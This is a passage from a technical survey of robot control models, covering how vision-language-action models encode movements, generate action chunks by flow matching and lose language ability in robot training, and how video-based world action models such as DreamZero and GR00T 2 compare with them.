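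However, as *RoboRSI* points out, a repair to a shared skill can affect every task that calls it. COAP's developers deal with this by making new options inactive unless a task asks for them, and by testing each change. They accept a change $\Delta$ only if

$$J(\theta + \Delta) \ge J(\theta) + \epsilon$$

where $J$ is the number of successful test episodes for the task and $\epsilon$ is a margin for chance variation. Before these episodes, they also check the planned movements for collisions. But the rule itself counts only successes. A change that completed more tasks and spilled more drinks would pass unless the benchmark treated a spill as a failure.

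Scores in this field, such as those from RoboDojo and the tests in *CaP-X*, measure whether a robot completes its task, not how often a human reviewer or an automatic checker would catch a dangerous program. To measure a reviewer's error rate, researchers would have to plant known hazards in robot programs and count how many the reviewer finds.

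## Robot policies built on vision-language models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can fold a shirt without reducing the cloth to a list of measurements, which code would have to do. Developers build a VLA from a vision-language model, which outputs words, so they first need a way to make it output numbers precise enough to move a robot arm.

### Movements as tokens

The first solution was to write movements as text. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two of Google's vision-language models on recordings from 13 robots in an office kitchen. Each training example was a question about what action the robot should take to carry out an instruction, with a string of eight whole numbers as the answer. Three numbers give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its rotation, one sets how far the gripper opens, and one signals whether the task is over.

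To turn a continuous quantity into a whole number, developers divide its range into 256 equal bins. OpenVLA, an open model in the style of RT-2, first rescales each quantity to run from −1 to 1, as Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VLANeXt Family*, describe. If the bins are numbered from 0, a command $a$ falls in bin

$$k = \left\lfloor 256 \cdot \frac{a+1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

and the robot decodes the bin as its midpoint:

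$$\hat{a} = -1 + \left(k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\frac{2}{256}$$

For a command of 0.30, the first formula gives 166.4 before rounding down, so the bin is 166. The second formula converts bin 166 back to about 0.301. The error is never more than half a bin, or about 0.004. If a value of 1 meant 10 centimetres, the largest error would be about 0.4 millimetres.

Each bin also needs a token. One of RT-2's two backbones already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so Brohan and colleagues used those. In the other, they reassigned the 256 least used tokens to the bins. When the prompt asks for a movement, the system restricts the model's output to action tokens, which guarantees a valid command but also prevents RT-2 from refusing in words. It could still output the signal that ends the task.

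This method has two weaknesses. The training loss depends only on the probability of the correct bin. If the correct bin is 166, the loss is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on neighbouring bin 167 or on bin 3. The method is also slow, because the model produces tokens one at a time. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three commands a second. A chunk of 50 action steps with seven numbers each would need 350 tokens.

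A tokenizer called FAST shortens the string of tokens. It describes the path of each joint as a sum of waves, rounds the size of each wave, and gives common combinations a single token. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model using FAST still took about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement, and took twice as long to clear a table as the paper's own model, which outputs continuous numbers.

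Continuous output can also be more accurate. Wu and colleagues trained the same model with different kinds of output and tested it on part of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. It succeeded 74.6% of the time with bins and 85.4% of the time when it predicted the numbers directly, a method called regression.

### Generating a chunk from noise

Regression has its own weakness, which is that it averages demonstrations that do the same task in different ways. Suppose a bowl stands between the gripper and a mug, and half the demonstrations pass it on the left and half on the right. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the two paths, which runs into the bowl.

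*Flow matching* avoids this, and Kadam and Parsa call it the current default in frontier systems. Let $x_1$ be a recorded action chunk and $x_0$ a list of random numbers of the same length. Training blends them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At $t=0$ the blend is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the recorded movement. In between, it travels in a straight line with velocity $x_1 - x_0$. The action expert $v_\theta$ receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the backbone's representation $o$ of the images and instruction. It learns to predict the velocity by minimising

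$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (x_1 - x_0)\big\rVert^2$$

Training takes a recorded movement, mixes in a random amount of noise, and penalises the expert for the squared error in its estimate of the direction from the noise to the movement. To produce a new movement, the system starts with fresh noise and takes a few short steps in the directions that the expert predicts. For example, if a single number starts at −0.50 and the expert predicts a velocity of 0.80 at every step, five steps of length 0.2 add 0.16 each and bring the number to 0.30.

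The expert sees only the blend, so its best prediction is an average over all the recorded movements that could have produced it. This sounds like the fault in regression, but the average changes as the noise clears. Let −1 mean passing the bowl on the left and +1 passing it on the right, each equally common. With noise from a standard normal distribution, the best prediction works out as

$$v(x,t) = \frac{\tanh\!\big(t x/(1-t)^2\big) - x}{1-t}$$

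At $t = 0.8$, a blend of 0.2 almost certainly came from a movement to the right. The velocity there is about 4, which brings the blend to 1 by $t = 1$. Similarly, a blend of −0.2 ends at −1. The random starting point determines which side the arm passes on, and in both cases the arm goes around the bowl.

An instruction to pass on the left should make that side more likely, but only if the expert uses the part of $o$ that represents the instruction. If it does not, the noise still determines the side and the arm still moves smoothly, so the quality of the movement would not show that the instruction had no effect.

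In tests by Wu and colleagues, flow matching beat regression only after they had improved other parts of the model.

### How the action expert reads the backbone

An action expert gets its information about the scene and the instruction through *attention*. The network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. It then compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens and adds up their values, giving more weight to those whose keys best match the query. The two VLAs below use attention differently.

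| | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Image encoder (400 million parameters) and language model (2.6 billion) | A vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters |
| Action expert | 300 million parameters, in the same stack of layers as the backbone | A separate network of 32 layers |
| What the expert reads | The backbone's keys and values, layer by layer | Embeddings that the backbone outputs |
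| Where it reads the words | Throughout the shared layers | At every fourth layer by default |

In π0.5 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the numbers of the action chunk pass through the transformer alongside the image and text tokens but have their own, smaller set of weights, an arrangement known as shared attention. The expert in GR00T N1.7 instead alternates between cross-attention layers, which read the backbone's embeddings, and self-attention layers, which relate the steps of the movement to one another. NVIDIA (2026) describes the backbone as reasoning about the task and the expert as turning the backbone's output into motor commands.

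*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* found that altered instructions affected the expert in GR00T N1.7 mainly in the early cross-attention layers, while in π0.5's expert the effects were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. The paper offers architecture only as a hypothesis for this difference, because the models differ in other ways too.

The choice of connection may matter less than the size of the policy network. Wu and colleagues compared a loose connection, a layer-by-layer connection, and a layer-by-layer connection with a small learned buffer. The buffered version performed only slightly better than the other two, while enlarging the policy network raised the success rate from 30.2% to 64.4%.

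In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, information flows only from the backbone to the expert, so the backbone can run once per chunk while the much smaller expert repeats its steps. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) presents JADE, a model whose backbone instead runs at every step, processing the unfinished movement together with the instruction. JADE succeeded 54.4% of the time on randomised scenes in the simulator RoboTwin 2.0, 8.4 percentage points more than π0.5.

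In *From Pixels to Actions*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) built NEO-VLA, another model whose expert also reads the backbone's keys and values. They hid the instruction from the expert at one layer at a time and measured how much the movement changed. The movement changed most when the instruction was hidden at the first layer, where the word vectors do not yet contain information from the image or from one another. The effect had a smaller peak about halfway up. The expert may therefore depend more on which words are present than on what the backbone computes from them, though this is one experiment on one model.

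### What π0.7 receives before it moves

In π0.7, Ai and colleagues combined a four-billion-parameter backbone, Google's Gemma 3, with an action expert of 860 million parameters. The model takes in up to four camera views, each with up to six frames from the preceding seconds. An encoder compresses each view's history to the size of a single frame. The prompt contains much more than an instruction:

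| Part of the prompt | Example | What it tells the model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Peel vegetables | The overall goal |
| Subtask | Pick up the peeler | The next step, from a person or the high-level policy |
| Speed | 8000 | The length of the episode in time steps |
| Quality | 5 | How well the robot did the task, from 1 to 5 |
| Mistake | False | Whether this stretch of movement contains an error |
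| Control mode | Joint | Whether to output joint angles or gripper positions |
| Subgoal images | Up to three pictures | How the scene should look a few seconds later |

The labels for speed, quality and mistakes let the developers train on clumsy and failed attempts. The policy can learn how a recording with a quality score of 2 differs from one with a score of 5, whereas without labels it would imitate a mixture of good and bad recordings. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed near the fast end of the recordings. A version trained without the labels did worse on all the tasks in the comparison, especially in tasks completed per hour.

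Ai and colleagues can also strengthen the labels' effect. At each step of flow matching, the system subtracts the prediction it makes without the labels from the one it makes with them, and moves further in the direction of the difference. The arithmetic is the same as in contrastive decoding. They apply this method to the labels to improve dexterity, but it could work on any part of the prompt, including the instruction.

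The subgoal images come from a separate image generator with 14 billion parameters. It receives the camera views and the subtask, and generates new images when the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. With a subgoal image in the prompt, the policy only has to predict the movement that leads from the current view to the subgoal, and it learns much faster. Ai and colleagues included subgoal images in a quarter of the training examples, and left out the subtask in 30% of those. A subtask can therefore guide the arm through an image, without the policy receiving the text. A person could check the image before the arm moves, but would have little time to object because a new one appears every few seconds.

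The expert generates 50 steps of movement at once, which is one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps and then switches to a newer prediction, so a changed instruction can take effect within about half a second, plus computation time. Training simulates lags of up to 240 milliseconds to prepare the model for the computation delay.

The labels describe how well and how fast to do a task. None marks a task the robot should not do at all, and the model could learn such a label only from recordings labeled that way.

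### What robot training erases

Training a VLA on robot recordings can erase much of the knowledge its backbone started with, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The loss measures only errors in movement, so nothing stops training from overwriting weights that the model needs for answering questions.

In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA the same tests as the vision-language model it was built from. The original model scored 42.5% on questions about text in pictures and 54.6% on questions about science diagrams. OpenVLA scored 0 on both. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, which is built on PaliGemma. PaliGemma scored 53.8% on general questions about pictures and 44.4% on questions about the state of objects around a robot. After robot training, these scores fell to 8.2% and 8.8%.

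These scores probably overstate the loss for control. A model that produces garbled text scores zero even if its internal vectors still distinguish a full mug from an empty one, and the action expert takes those vectors as input, not the text. A low score therefore shows only that the model can no longer give the answer in text.

Some of the damage comes from the expert itself. It starts with random weights, while the backbone has already had its general training. When training corrects an error in the movement, the correction passes back through the expert into the backbone. If $h$ stands for the backbone's keys and values and $\theta_b$ for its weights, the correction has two factors:

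$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_b} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta_b}$$

The first factor depends on the expert's weights, so early in training it is close to random and moves the backbone's weights in arbitrary directions. Driess and colleagues think this interference explains why π0, the predecessor of π0.5, often failed to follow instructions. In one example, they told the robot to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

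### Blocking the expert's corrections

The simplest protection is to freeze the backbone and train only the expert. Driess and colleagues report 0% performance with this method on real robots, which they attribute to the lack of robot data in the backbone's original training. The method can work on easier tasks or with other backbones. With three backbones on LIBERO, Fan and colleagues got average success rates of 79.5% to 90.9%, compared with 90.8% to 95.3% when they trained the whole model. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) kept the backbone of GR00T N1.7 frozen when adapting it to new simulated tasks.

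Driess and colleagues proposed *knowledge insulation*, which blocks only the corrections that come from the expert. In the attention layers, the output for the action tokens becomes

$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}\,V_a$$

Here $V_b$ and $V_a$ are the values of the backbone and the expert, and the $P$ terms are the attention weights. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", leaves its input unchanged when the network computes a movement but treats it as a constant when the network computes gradients. It also applies to the backbone's keys, which go into $P_{ab}$. The expert can therefore use the backbone's keys and values without its gradients changing the backbone's weights.

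The backbone still has to learn what matters for movement, so it is trained at the same time to predict each action chunk as FAST tokens. The expert cannot see these tokens, because it could copy the actions from them. On the robot, only the expert produces movements. Each training step takes about 20% more computation, but π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. The insulated model also followed instructions better than π0 did. Driess and colleagues say its instruction following is still far from perfect, probably because the scenes in the training data often predict the task so well that the policy can choose its actions without using the instruction.

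The term "insulation" somewhat overstates what the method does, because training the backbone to predict FAST tokens also uses robot data and changes the backbone's weights directly. The training signal is steadier than the one from an untrained expert, but it contains no more information about diagrams or household chemicals.

### Web data alongside robot data

To keep that information, developers can continue training the model on questions and captions from the web while it learns to control the robot, as RT-2 did. The web examples add a term to the loss that rises if the model loses its ability to answer, so training has to find weights that work for both tasks.

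NEO-VLA gives the clearest evidence that this matters for movement as well as for conversation. Instead of a separate image encoder, the model uses a small network that turns each 32-by-32-pixel square into a token, and its two-billion-parameter backbone processes these tokens together with the words. Fan and colleagues trained two versions from the same checkpoint, one on robot data alone and the other on robot data mixed with general questions about pictures.

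| Test | Starting checkpoint | Robot data and general questions | Robot data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about pictures (MMBench) | 82.7% | 81.2% | No valid text |
| Photographs of everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 66.8% | 68.4% | No valid text |
| Questions about charts (ChartQA) | 80.8% | 80.4% | No valid text |
| Robot tasks in randomised scenes (RoboTwin 2.0) | – | 69.4% | 10.7% |

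For the last row, the policies learned from demonstrations in tidy simulated scenes and were tested in randomised ones. The jointly trained version succeeded 75.8% of the time in tidy scenes and only about six points less often in randomised ones. The action-only version is compared only in randomised scenes, so it is unclear whether it generalised badly or had become a worse policy everywhere. Results for other models in the paper make poor generalisation plausible. FastWAM, for example, fell from 77.8% in tidy scenes to 1.9% in randomised ones.

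Fan and colleagues conclude that preserving the backbone's understanding produces the stronger policy, but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that training on the mixture does. The general questions came with widely varied pictures, which might have kept the model's vision robust even if its verbal knowledge had no effect on the arm. A control with the same pictures and meaningless questions could help separate the two explanations. Understanding also did not make the policy flexible about goals. On another benchmark, NEO-VLA succeeded 98.0% of the time when the instruction was reworded but 6.3% when the task itself changed.

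Web data does not always help this much. Kadam and Parsa note that in tests of π0.5, it mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. The model's training data was already varied, with 97.6% of first-stage examples coming from sources other than the household robots it was meant to control, including other kinds of robot. π0.5 scored only 8.2% on question answering, so web data did not preserve that ability either. The proportions of the data mixture probably matter, and Hancock and colleagues point out that finding good ones takes many expensive training runs.

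### Restoring the old weights

Aissi and colleagues repair a model after training instead. Since π0.5 and PaliGemma have the same backbone architecture, they can subtract one set of weights from the other and see exactly what robot training changed. For each weight matrix, a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the change into separate directions, ordered by size. The repaired matrix is

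$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$$

where $\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$ is one direction of change. A coefficient $\alpha_k$ of 1 keeps that change and 0 undoes it. Only the coefficients are trained, on a mixture of robot movements and picture captions.

The merged model scored 48.7% on general questions about pictures, close to PaliGemma's 53.8%. It succeeded on 88 to 93% of LIBERO tasks, compared with 88 to 96% for π0.5. Cruder ways of mixing the old and new weights produced policies that failed at nearly all tasks. A plain average gave π0-FAST, a related VLA, a success rate of 0%. Using one coefficient per layer on π0.5 restored much of the language ability but left success rates below 7%.

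This suggests that the changes needed for movement are largely separable from the ones that damaged language. It does not show that π0.5 had kept its knowledge, because the method restores the original weights. Aissi and colleagues chose the coefficients using LIBERO demonstrations and tested on the same family of tasks, so the repaired policy might do less well on other tasks.

### Movements in plain words

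Hancock and colleagues tried to avoid the damage by making robot data resemble what the backbone had already learned. They had Gemini rewrite robot recordings as text. For each part of a task, the text names the subtask, roughly describes the motion ("move down and slightly forward"), and then gives the distances as ordinary numbers. Before any robot training, their backbone, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, assigned far higher probability to this text than to strings of reserved action tokens.

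Small adjustments to the weights were therefore enough. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,000 by 4,000, it contains 16 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction needs only 128,000 across $B$ and $A$. This limits how much the training can overwrite. The resulting model, VLM2VLA, kept more than 85% of its backbone's performance on questions about pictures, without any web data in the mixture.

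The model is poorly suited to fast or delicate tasks. One cycle of text and movement took a median of 6.1 seconds, and the model can move the gripper but not rotate it. It also relies on Gemini to detect when a subtask is finished. OpenVLA did better on simple tasks from the training data, probably because it was trained on many more recordings.

In the most informative comparison, Hancock and colleagues tested VLM2VLA, which writes its movements in ordinary text, against a model with the same backbone, recordings and low-rank training that wrote its digits with ten rarely used tokens. The two models answered questions about pictures about equally well. When asked to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who was not in the robot data, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the other model in 30%. Both models had kept their general knowledge, but VLM2VLA made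 better use of it when choosing what to pick up.

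## Robot policies built on video models, with text added

Developers make a *world action model* (WAM) by training a video model to output movements along with frames, whereas a VLA starts from a model that handles words. The video model has already learned from footage how objects slide, fall and bend. Instructions usually reach it through a separate text encoder, so WAMs are the clearest case of language attached to a system that doesn't itself work in language.

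### From a sentence to frames and movements

When someone tells the kitchen robot to pick up the mug, a text encoder such as T5 or CLIP converts the sentence into vectors. The video model starts with the current camera image and random noise in place of the future frames, then removes the noise in several steps. At each step, its layers take in the text vectors through attention, so the words can affect the frames. An action expert uses the video model's internal state to produce the movements, often by flow matching. *SG-WAM* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates nine future frames and 36 steps of movement at a time.

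If $o$ is the current observation, $l$ the instruction, $v$ the future frames and $a$ the movements, a WAM estimates

$$p(a,v\mid o,l) = p(v\mid o,l)\;p(a\mid o,l,v)$$

The first factor covers what should happen in the scene, and the second covers which movements would make it happen. The factorization follows from a general rule of probability, so it holds whether a system produces $v$ and $a$ together or one after the other. *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that early systems generated future frames first, then inferred the movements from those frames and the current view. If the second step doesn't receive the instruction, it becomes $p(a\mid o,v)$, and the instruction can affect the arm only through the video.

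Suppose, with invented numbers, that the video model shows the arm reaching for the mug 40% of the time and for the bowl 60% of the time, and that the arm correctly reproduces the video in 95% of attempts. The robot then picks up the mug in 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%, of attempts. Perfect movements would raise this only to 40%, but a video model that always showed the arm reaching for the mug would raise it to 95%.

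The first factor doesn't involve a robot's recorded movements, so it can learn from ordinary captioned video. Yang and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks for which their model had no recorded movements. After training on movements and videos from other tasks, the model succeeded in 11.8% of attempts in tidy scenes. Adding videos of the five new tasks raised this to 34.4%.

By default, the model predicts frames only during training, to shape its weights. Skipping this step while the robot runs saves time but also removes a preview that a person could check before the arm moves. In a slower mode, the model predicts a future frame for each of several candidate action chunks, a second network scores these frames, and the robot carries out the chunk whose frame scores best.

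### Strengthening the pull of the text

A video model may respond only weakly to its text input. *Classifier-free guidance* amplifies the response, much as Ai and colleagues strengthen the labels in π0.7's prompt. During training, developers leave out the text in some examples, so that the same network learns to predict both with and without it. When the model runs, it makes both predictions at each step and combines them:

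$$\tilde{u} = u_\theta(x,\varnothing) + w\,\big[u_\theta(x,l) - u_\theta(x,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the partly denoised video, $u_\theta$ is the predicted direction for removing noise, and $\varnothing$ means no text. The text has no effect at $w=0$, $w=1$ gives the ordinary prediction with text, and a higher $w$ strengthens the text's effect.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a video given an instruction is proportional to $p(x)\,p(l\mid x)$. The second term measures how well the instruction fits the video. Guidance raises it to the power $w$:

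$$p(x)\,p(l\mid x)^w \;\propto\; p(x)^{1-w}\,p(x\mid l)^w$$

Taking logarithms turns the powers into weights of $1-w$ and $w$, the same weights that the predictions without and with text have in the first formula. An older method trained a separate classifier to estimate $p(l\mid x)$. This method uses the difference between the two predictions instead, which is why it is called classifier-free.

For example, one number could describe sideways movement, positive towards a bowl on the right and negative towards a mug on the left. Without text the model predicts 0.5, and with "pick up the mug" it predicts 0.2, which is still towards the bowl. With $w=3$ the result is 0.5 + 3 × (−0.3) = −0.4, towards the mug. With $w=10$ it is −2.5, which may be larger than any movement in the training data. If the text did not change the prediction, no value of $w$ would help.

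### DreamZero and GR00T 2

The main claim for WAMs is the title of Ye, Ge and colleagues' 2026 paper on DreamZero, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*. "Zero-shot" means the robot attempts a task without demonstrations of it. *World Pilot* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) groups DreamZero with Cosmos Policy and mimic-video, two other WAMs pretrained on video, and says that what these models learn about changing scenes transfers to other robots and visual conditions.

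NVIDIA announced GR00T 2 in November 2026. It is a WAM in which a single network predicts future frames and movements, whereas its predecessor, GR00T N1.7, was a VLA. Huxiu's *英伟达发布GR00T 2机器人基础模型，通用大模型加速进入具身智能领域* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained GR00T 2 on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers, and 23,500 hours of data from remotely controlled robots. As NVIDIA increased the amount of human video, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

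NVIDIA also tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not done before. The first figure below comes from Huxiu and the others from Docca.

| Demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One | 71% |
| Five | 95% |

Docca reports that, without demonstrations, the robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. This is much weaker than an 80% success rate, because a robot with a 15% chance of success per attempt would complete a task at least once in ten attempts about 80% of the time.

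These averages don't separate following an instruction from guessing the task from the scene. If the counter holds a sponge and a spill, a robot that wipes up the spill may not have needed the instruction. For complex tasks, NVIDIA adds a reasoning model above GR00T 2 to plan and check the work. With this addition, the robot assembled each of three kinds of toy 97 or 98 times out of 100, Huxiu reports.

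GR00T 2 may also contain more language than a typical WAM. Docca says it builds on Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of world models, but doesn't name the version. NVIDIA describes the latest version, Cosmos 3, as a video generator paired with a reasoning model that produces its output token by token.

### Better physics, weaker language?

The two designs are usually compared by what they learn in pretraining. Kadam and Parsa relay the view of UniWAM's developers that models learn how scenes change from video, and what things mean from images and text. Yang and colleagues add that most WAMs use video models that cannot generate language, which limits their planning. If this is right, WAMs should do better than VLAs when physical conditions change, and worse when the task depends on understanding the instruction.

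Lin and colleagues compared policies on a real robot, training each on the same 100 demonstrations per task for the same number of steps. The tasks were stacking blocks, folding towels, putting fruit on a plate and closing a container. They also tested the policies under changed conditions, including new objects, heights and positions.

| Policy | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
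| π0.5 (VLA) | 42.5% | 10.6% |
| ABot-M0 (VLA) | 60.0% | 18.8% |
| Cosmos Policy (WAM) | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| World Pilot (ABot-M0 with predictions from Cosmos Policy) | 81.3% | 66.3% |

The WAM did about as well as the better VLA, so its video pretraining gave no clear advantage by itself. But the policies differed in their original training data and architecture, and each was tested in only 20 trials per setting.

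The most common test for comparing how WAMs and VLAs handle language is the part of LIBERO-Plus that rewords the instructions for simulated tabletop tasks. In published comparisons, WAMs score from 41.6% (WorldVLA) to 90.6% (4D-WAM), and VLAs from 23.0% (OpenVLA) to 91.4%. These overlapping ranges are hard to interpret because rewording would also not affect a policy that ignored the instruction. Lin and colleagues point out that the LIBERO-Plus paper interprets a high score as insensitivity to wording, and they use the score only as a sanity check.

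LIBERO's Goal tasks are too easy to settle the question, although *JEPA-VLA* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a test of instruction following. Most recent WAMs and VLAs succeed in 93 to 98% of attempts. In *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a policy whose language network started from random weights still reached 95.2%. Robot demonstrations alone are apparently enough for a policy to learn to tell these few instructions apart.

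Differences in training can also outweigh the difference between designs. Yang and colleagues list FastWAM at 91.8% on randomised scenes in RoboTwin 2.0, after training that included many such scenes. It scored 1.9% in Fan and colleagues' test, where it was trained only on tidy scenes. Model size is another confounder. On LIBERO, Wu and colleagues' WAM did better than their VLA built from the same recipe, but so did a larger version of that VLA.

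A better comparison would train both designs on the same robot recordings, with a similar number of parameters, then test them in scenes with several visible objects, changing only which object the instruction names.

### Why the video may drift from the instruction

He and colleagues attribute WAMs' errors in following instructions to the text encoder. It processes the sentence without any input from the scene, so "carrot" produces the same vectors whether the carrot is in the sink, on the counter or absent. The video model has to match those vectors to the right part of the picture, but He and colleagues say it relies mainly on visual cues and, when the wording is unfamiliar, drifts towards the most noticeable object.

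Videos that a WAM generated from the same starting picture under new instructions illustrate this. In one, the arm put a bottle on the stove instead of in the microwave. In another, it reached for a different item instead of a carrot in the sink. The action expert depends on the video model's features, so such errors can carry over to the robot's movements.

These are selected examples, with no count of how often each error occurs. A separate text encoder can't fully explain the errors, because VLAs process the words and the picture in one network, and the two that Jiang and colleagues tested still reached for the wrong object. Ji and colleagues made a WAM pick up the named object far more often just by amplifying the instruction signal inside it, so the text vectors must often have held enough information already.

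### Adding a language model to a WAM

SG-WAM adds a vision-language model with two billion parameters, which receives the instruction and the camera image together. It predicts two feature maps for four future moments. One should match the features that SigLIP2, an encoder trained on captions, would extract from the real future frames, and it roughly represents which objects the task involves. The other should match the features of a depth-estimation model, and it roughly represents where things are in space.

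The video model receives the combined maps at every layer, along with the original text vectors. During training, He and colleagues omit the maps 15% of the time so that classifier-free guidance can later strengthen their effect.

On LIBERO, SG-WAM succeeded in 98.7% of 2,000 trials, compared with 97.2% for a version that used only the text vectors, a difference of 30 trials. Removing the vision-language model also makes the system smaller, so this comparison alone can't show that grounding the words in the scene caused the gain. But removing only the caption-related map led to 20 fewer successes, compared with eight fewer for the depth-related map, which gives some support to the grounding explanation. On a real two-armed robot, SG-WAM beat two other WAMs on all four tasks, with the largest gains where it had to choose the named objects among distractors and place them in order.

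Yang and colleagues instead replace the video backbone with a vision-language model. Their system, WLA-0, first writes the next subtask in words, then produces a small set of vectors describing how the scene should change. One expert module uses these vectors to predict a future frame, and another uses them to produce the robot's movements. People can read the subtasks, unlike SG-WAM's feature maps.

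The written subtasks helped most on RMBench, a set of simulated tasks that require memory. WLA-0 averaged 56.5% on four tasks, and a version trained without subtasks averaged 17.3%. On a button-pressing task, the scores were 74% and 1%. WLA-0 keeps a list of the subtasks it has finished, which works as a written memory. The result is weaker evidence about instruction following, because Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so no model had to choose between tasks.

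WLA-0 ran with subtasks switched off for the shorter tasks in RoboTwin 2.0. It scored 92.9% in tidy scenes, and 91.0% when trained without predicting frames, so learning to predict frames made only a small difference in this model.

### Adding video features to a VLA

World Pilot works in the opposite direction. It keeps a VLA, ABot-M0, in control of the arm and adds predictions from Cosmos Policy, whose weights stay fixed. If $H$ stands for the vectors in the VLA's language backbone and $D$ for the WAM's internal description of the coming scene, the VLA uses

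$$\bar{H} = H + \mathrm{CrossAttn}(H, D)$$

Each vector in $H$ can therefore take in the parts of the prediction relevant to it. The WAM also outputs a proposed series of movements, which World Pilot compresses into a single token for the action expert. This token conveys the rough motion without tying the expert to every step.

In JEPA-VLA, which is simpler, Miao and colleagues give a VLA the features that a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder extracts from the two latest frames. Wu and colleagues found that simply giving their VLA more past frames did not help, so the extra frame may not help by itself.

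In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a more controlled comparison. They added future prediction to one VLA with a two-billion-parameter backbone in four ways, keeping the training procedure the same. The table shows LIBERO-Plus scores before and after each addition, and includes only the best of their four versions.

| Addition to the VLA | All altered scenes | Camera moved | Instruction reworded |
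|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions from a WAM (World Pilot) | 80.5 → 84.7% | 60.4 → 82.8% | 86.4 → 87.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 features (JEPA-VLA) | 18.9 → 25.6% | 0.1 → 0.4% | 43.9 → 54.4% |
| A parallel network that predicts future features (Ma and colleagues) | 71.8 → 76.2% | 48.2 → 59.7% | 91.4 → 91.6% |

The additions helped the two stronger systems much more with a moved camera than with a reworded instruction. In the other three versions Ma and colleagues tested, scores on reworded instructions fell slightly, to between 88.5% and 91.2%.

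JEPA-VLA's larger gain on reworded instructions came from a weak policy trained on a tenth of the usual data. The same policy's score on LIBERO's Goal tasks stayed at 87.8%, while its score on long tasks rose from 25.8% to 41.0%. Miao and colleagues also added the features to a stronger VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, and report a gain of 6.1 points on LIBERO. They measured this against their own run of OpenVLA-OFT, which used a smaller batch size to save computation. The gain over OpenVLA-OFT's published score is about one point.

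World Pilot's large lead on the real robot is more impressive, but it may partly come from combining two pretrained models, since the policies it beat each have one. The extra model also has to run at every decision, which makes World Pilot less suitable for fast reactions. The WAM receives the same instruction as the VLA, so its predictions could pull the arm towards the wrong object if the WAM misinterprets the instruction.

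### Actions written as phrases

LaLa-World uses language to describe the robot's actions instead of its task. It is a *latent* world model, which predicts an encoder's vectors for the next frame instead of the pixels. Such models usually receive actions as numbers, which mean different things in different datasets. For example, [2, 4] might describe distances for one robot and forces for another. Song and colleagues convert the numbers into phrases such as "move 2 left and 4 up" so that one model can learn from many kinds of robot and simulation. It can also learn from captioned videos and edited pictures, where the caption or editing instruction takes the place of the action.

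The predictor is a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. To plan, the system samples several sequences of movements, writes them as phrases, and predicts the scene each would produce. It ranks the sequences by how close the predicted scene is to an encoded image of the goal, as V-JEPA 2's robot planner does. It then samples new movements close to the best ones and repeats these steps.

Rewording is a more meaningful test here than in LIBERO-Plus, because a model that ignored the phrases would predict the same result for every series of movements and could not choose between them. When Song and colleagues reworded the phrases, for example from "move the gripper" to "shift the robot hand", the score of a version trained only on robot and simulation data fell from 59.3 to 52.5 points. The score of a version with pictures and videos in its training data barely changed, from 61.6 to 61.0.

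LaLa-World was also compared with RAEv2, a world model that generates its predictions from noise. The two models had the same encoder, training data and phrases, and were about the same size. Within 12 hours of training, LaLa-World reached 59.4% and RAEv2 at most 48.0%. LaLa-World also planned 13.9 times as fast as the more accurate RAEv2 setting. However, LaLa-World started from a language model and RAEv2 from a pretrained generator, so some of LaLa-World's lead may come from understanding the phrases better, and some from predicting vectors directly.

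LaLa-World takes its goal as a picture, so a person can't ask it in words to put the mug in the sink. Song and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it into a policy that takes a task instruction and outputs movements. This policy succeeded in 97.7% of LIBERO trials, compared with 95.7% for a policy that started from the same language model without the world-model training.

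## Interactive generated worlds steered by text

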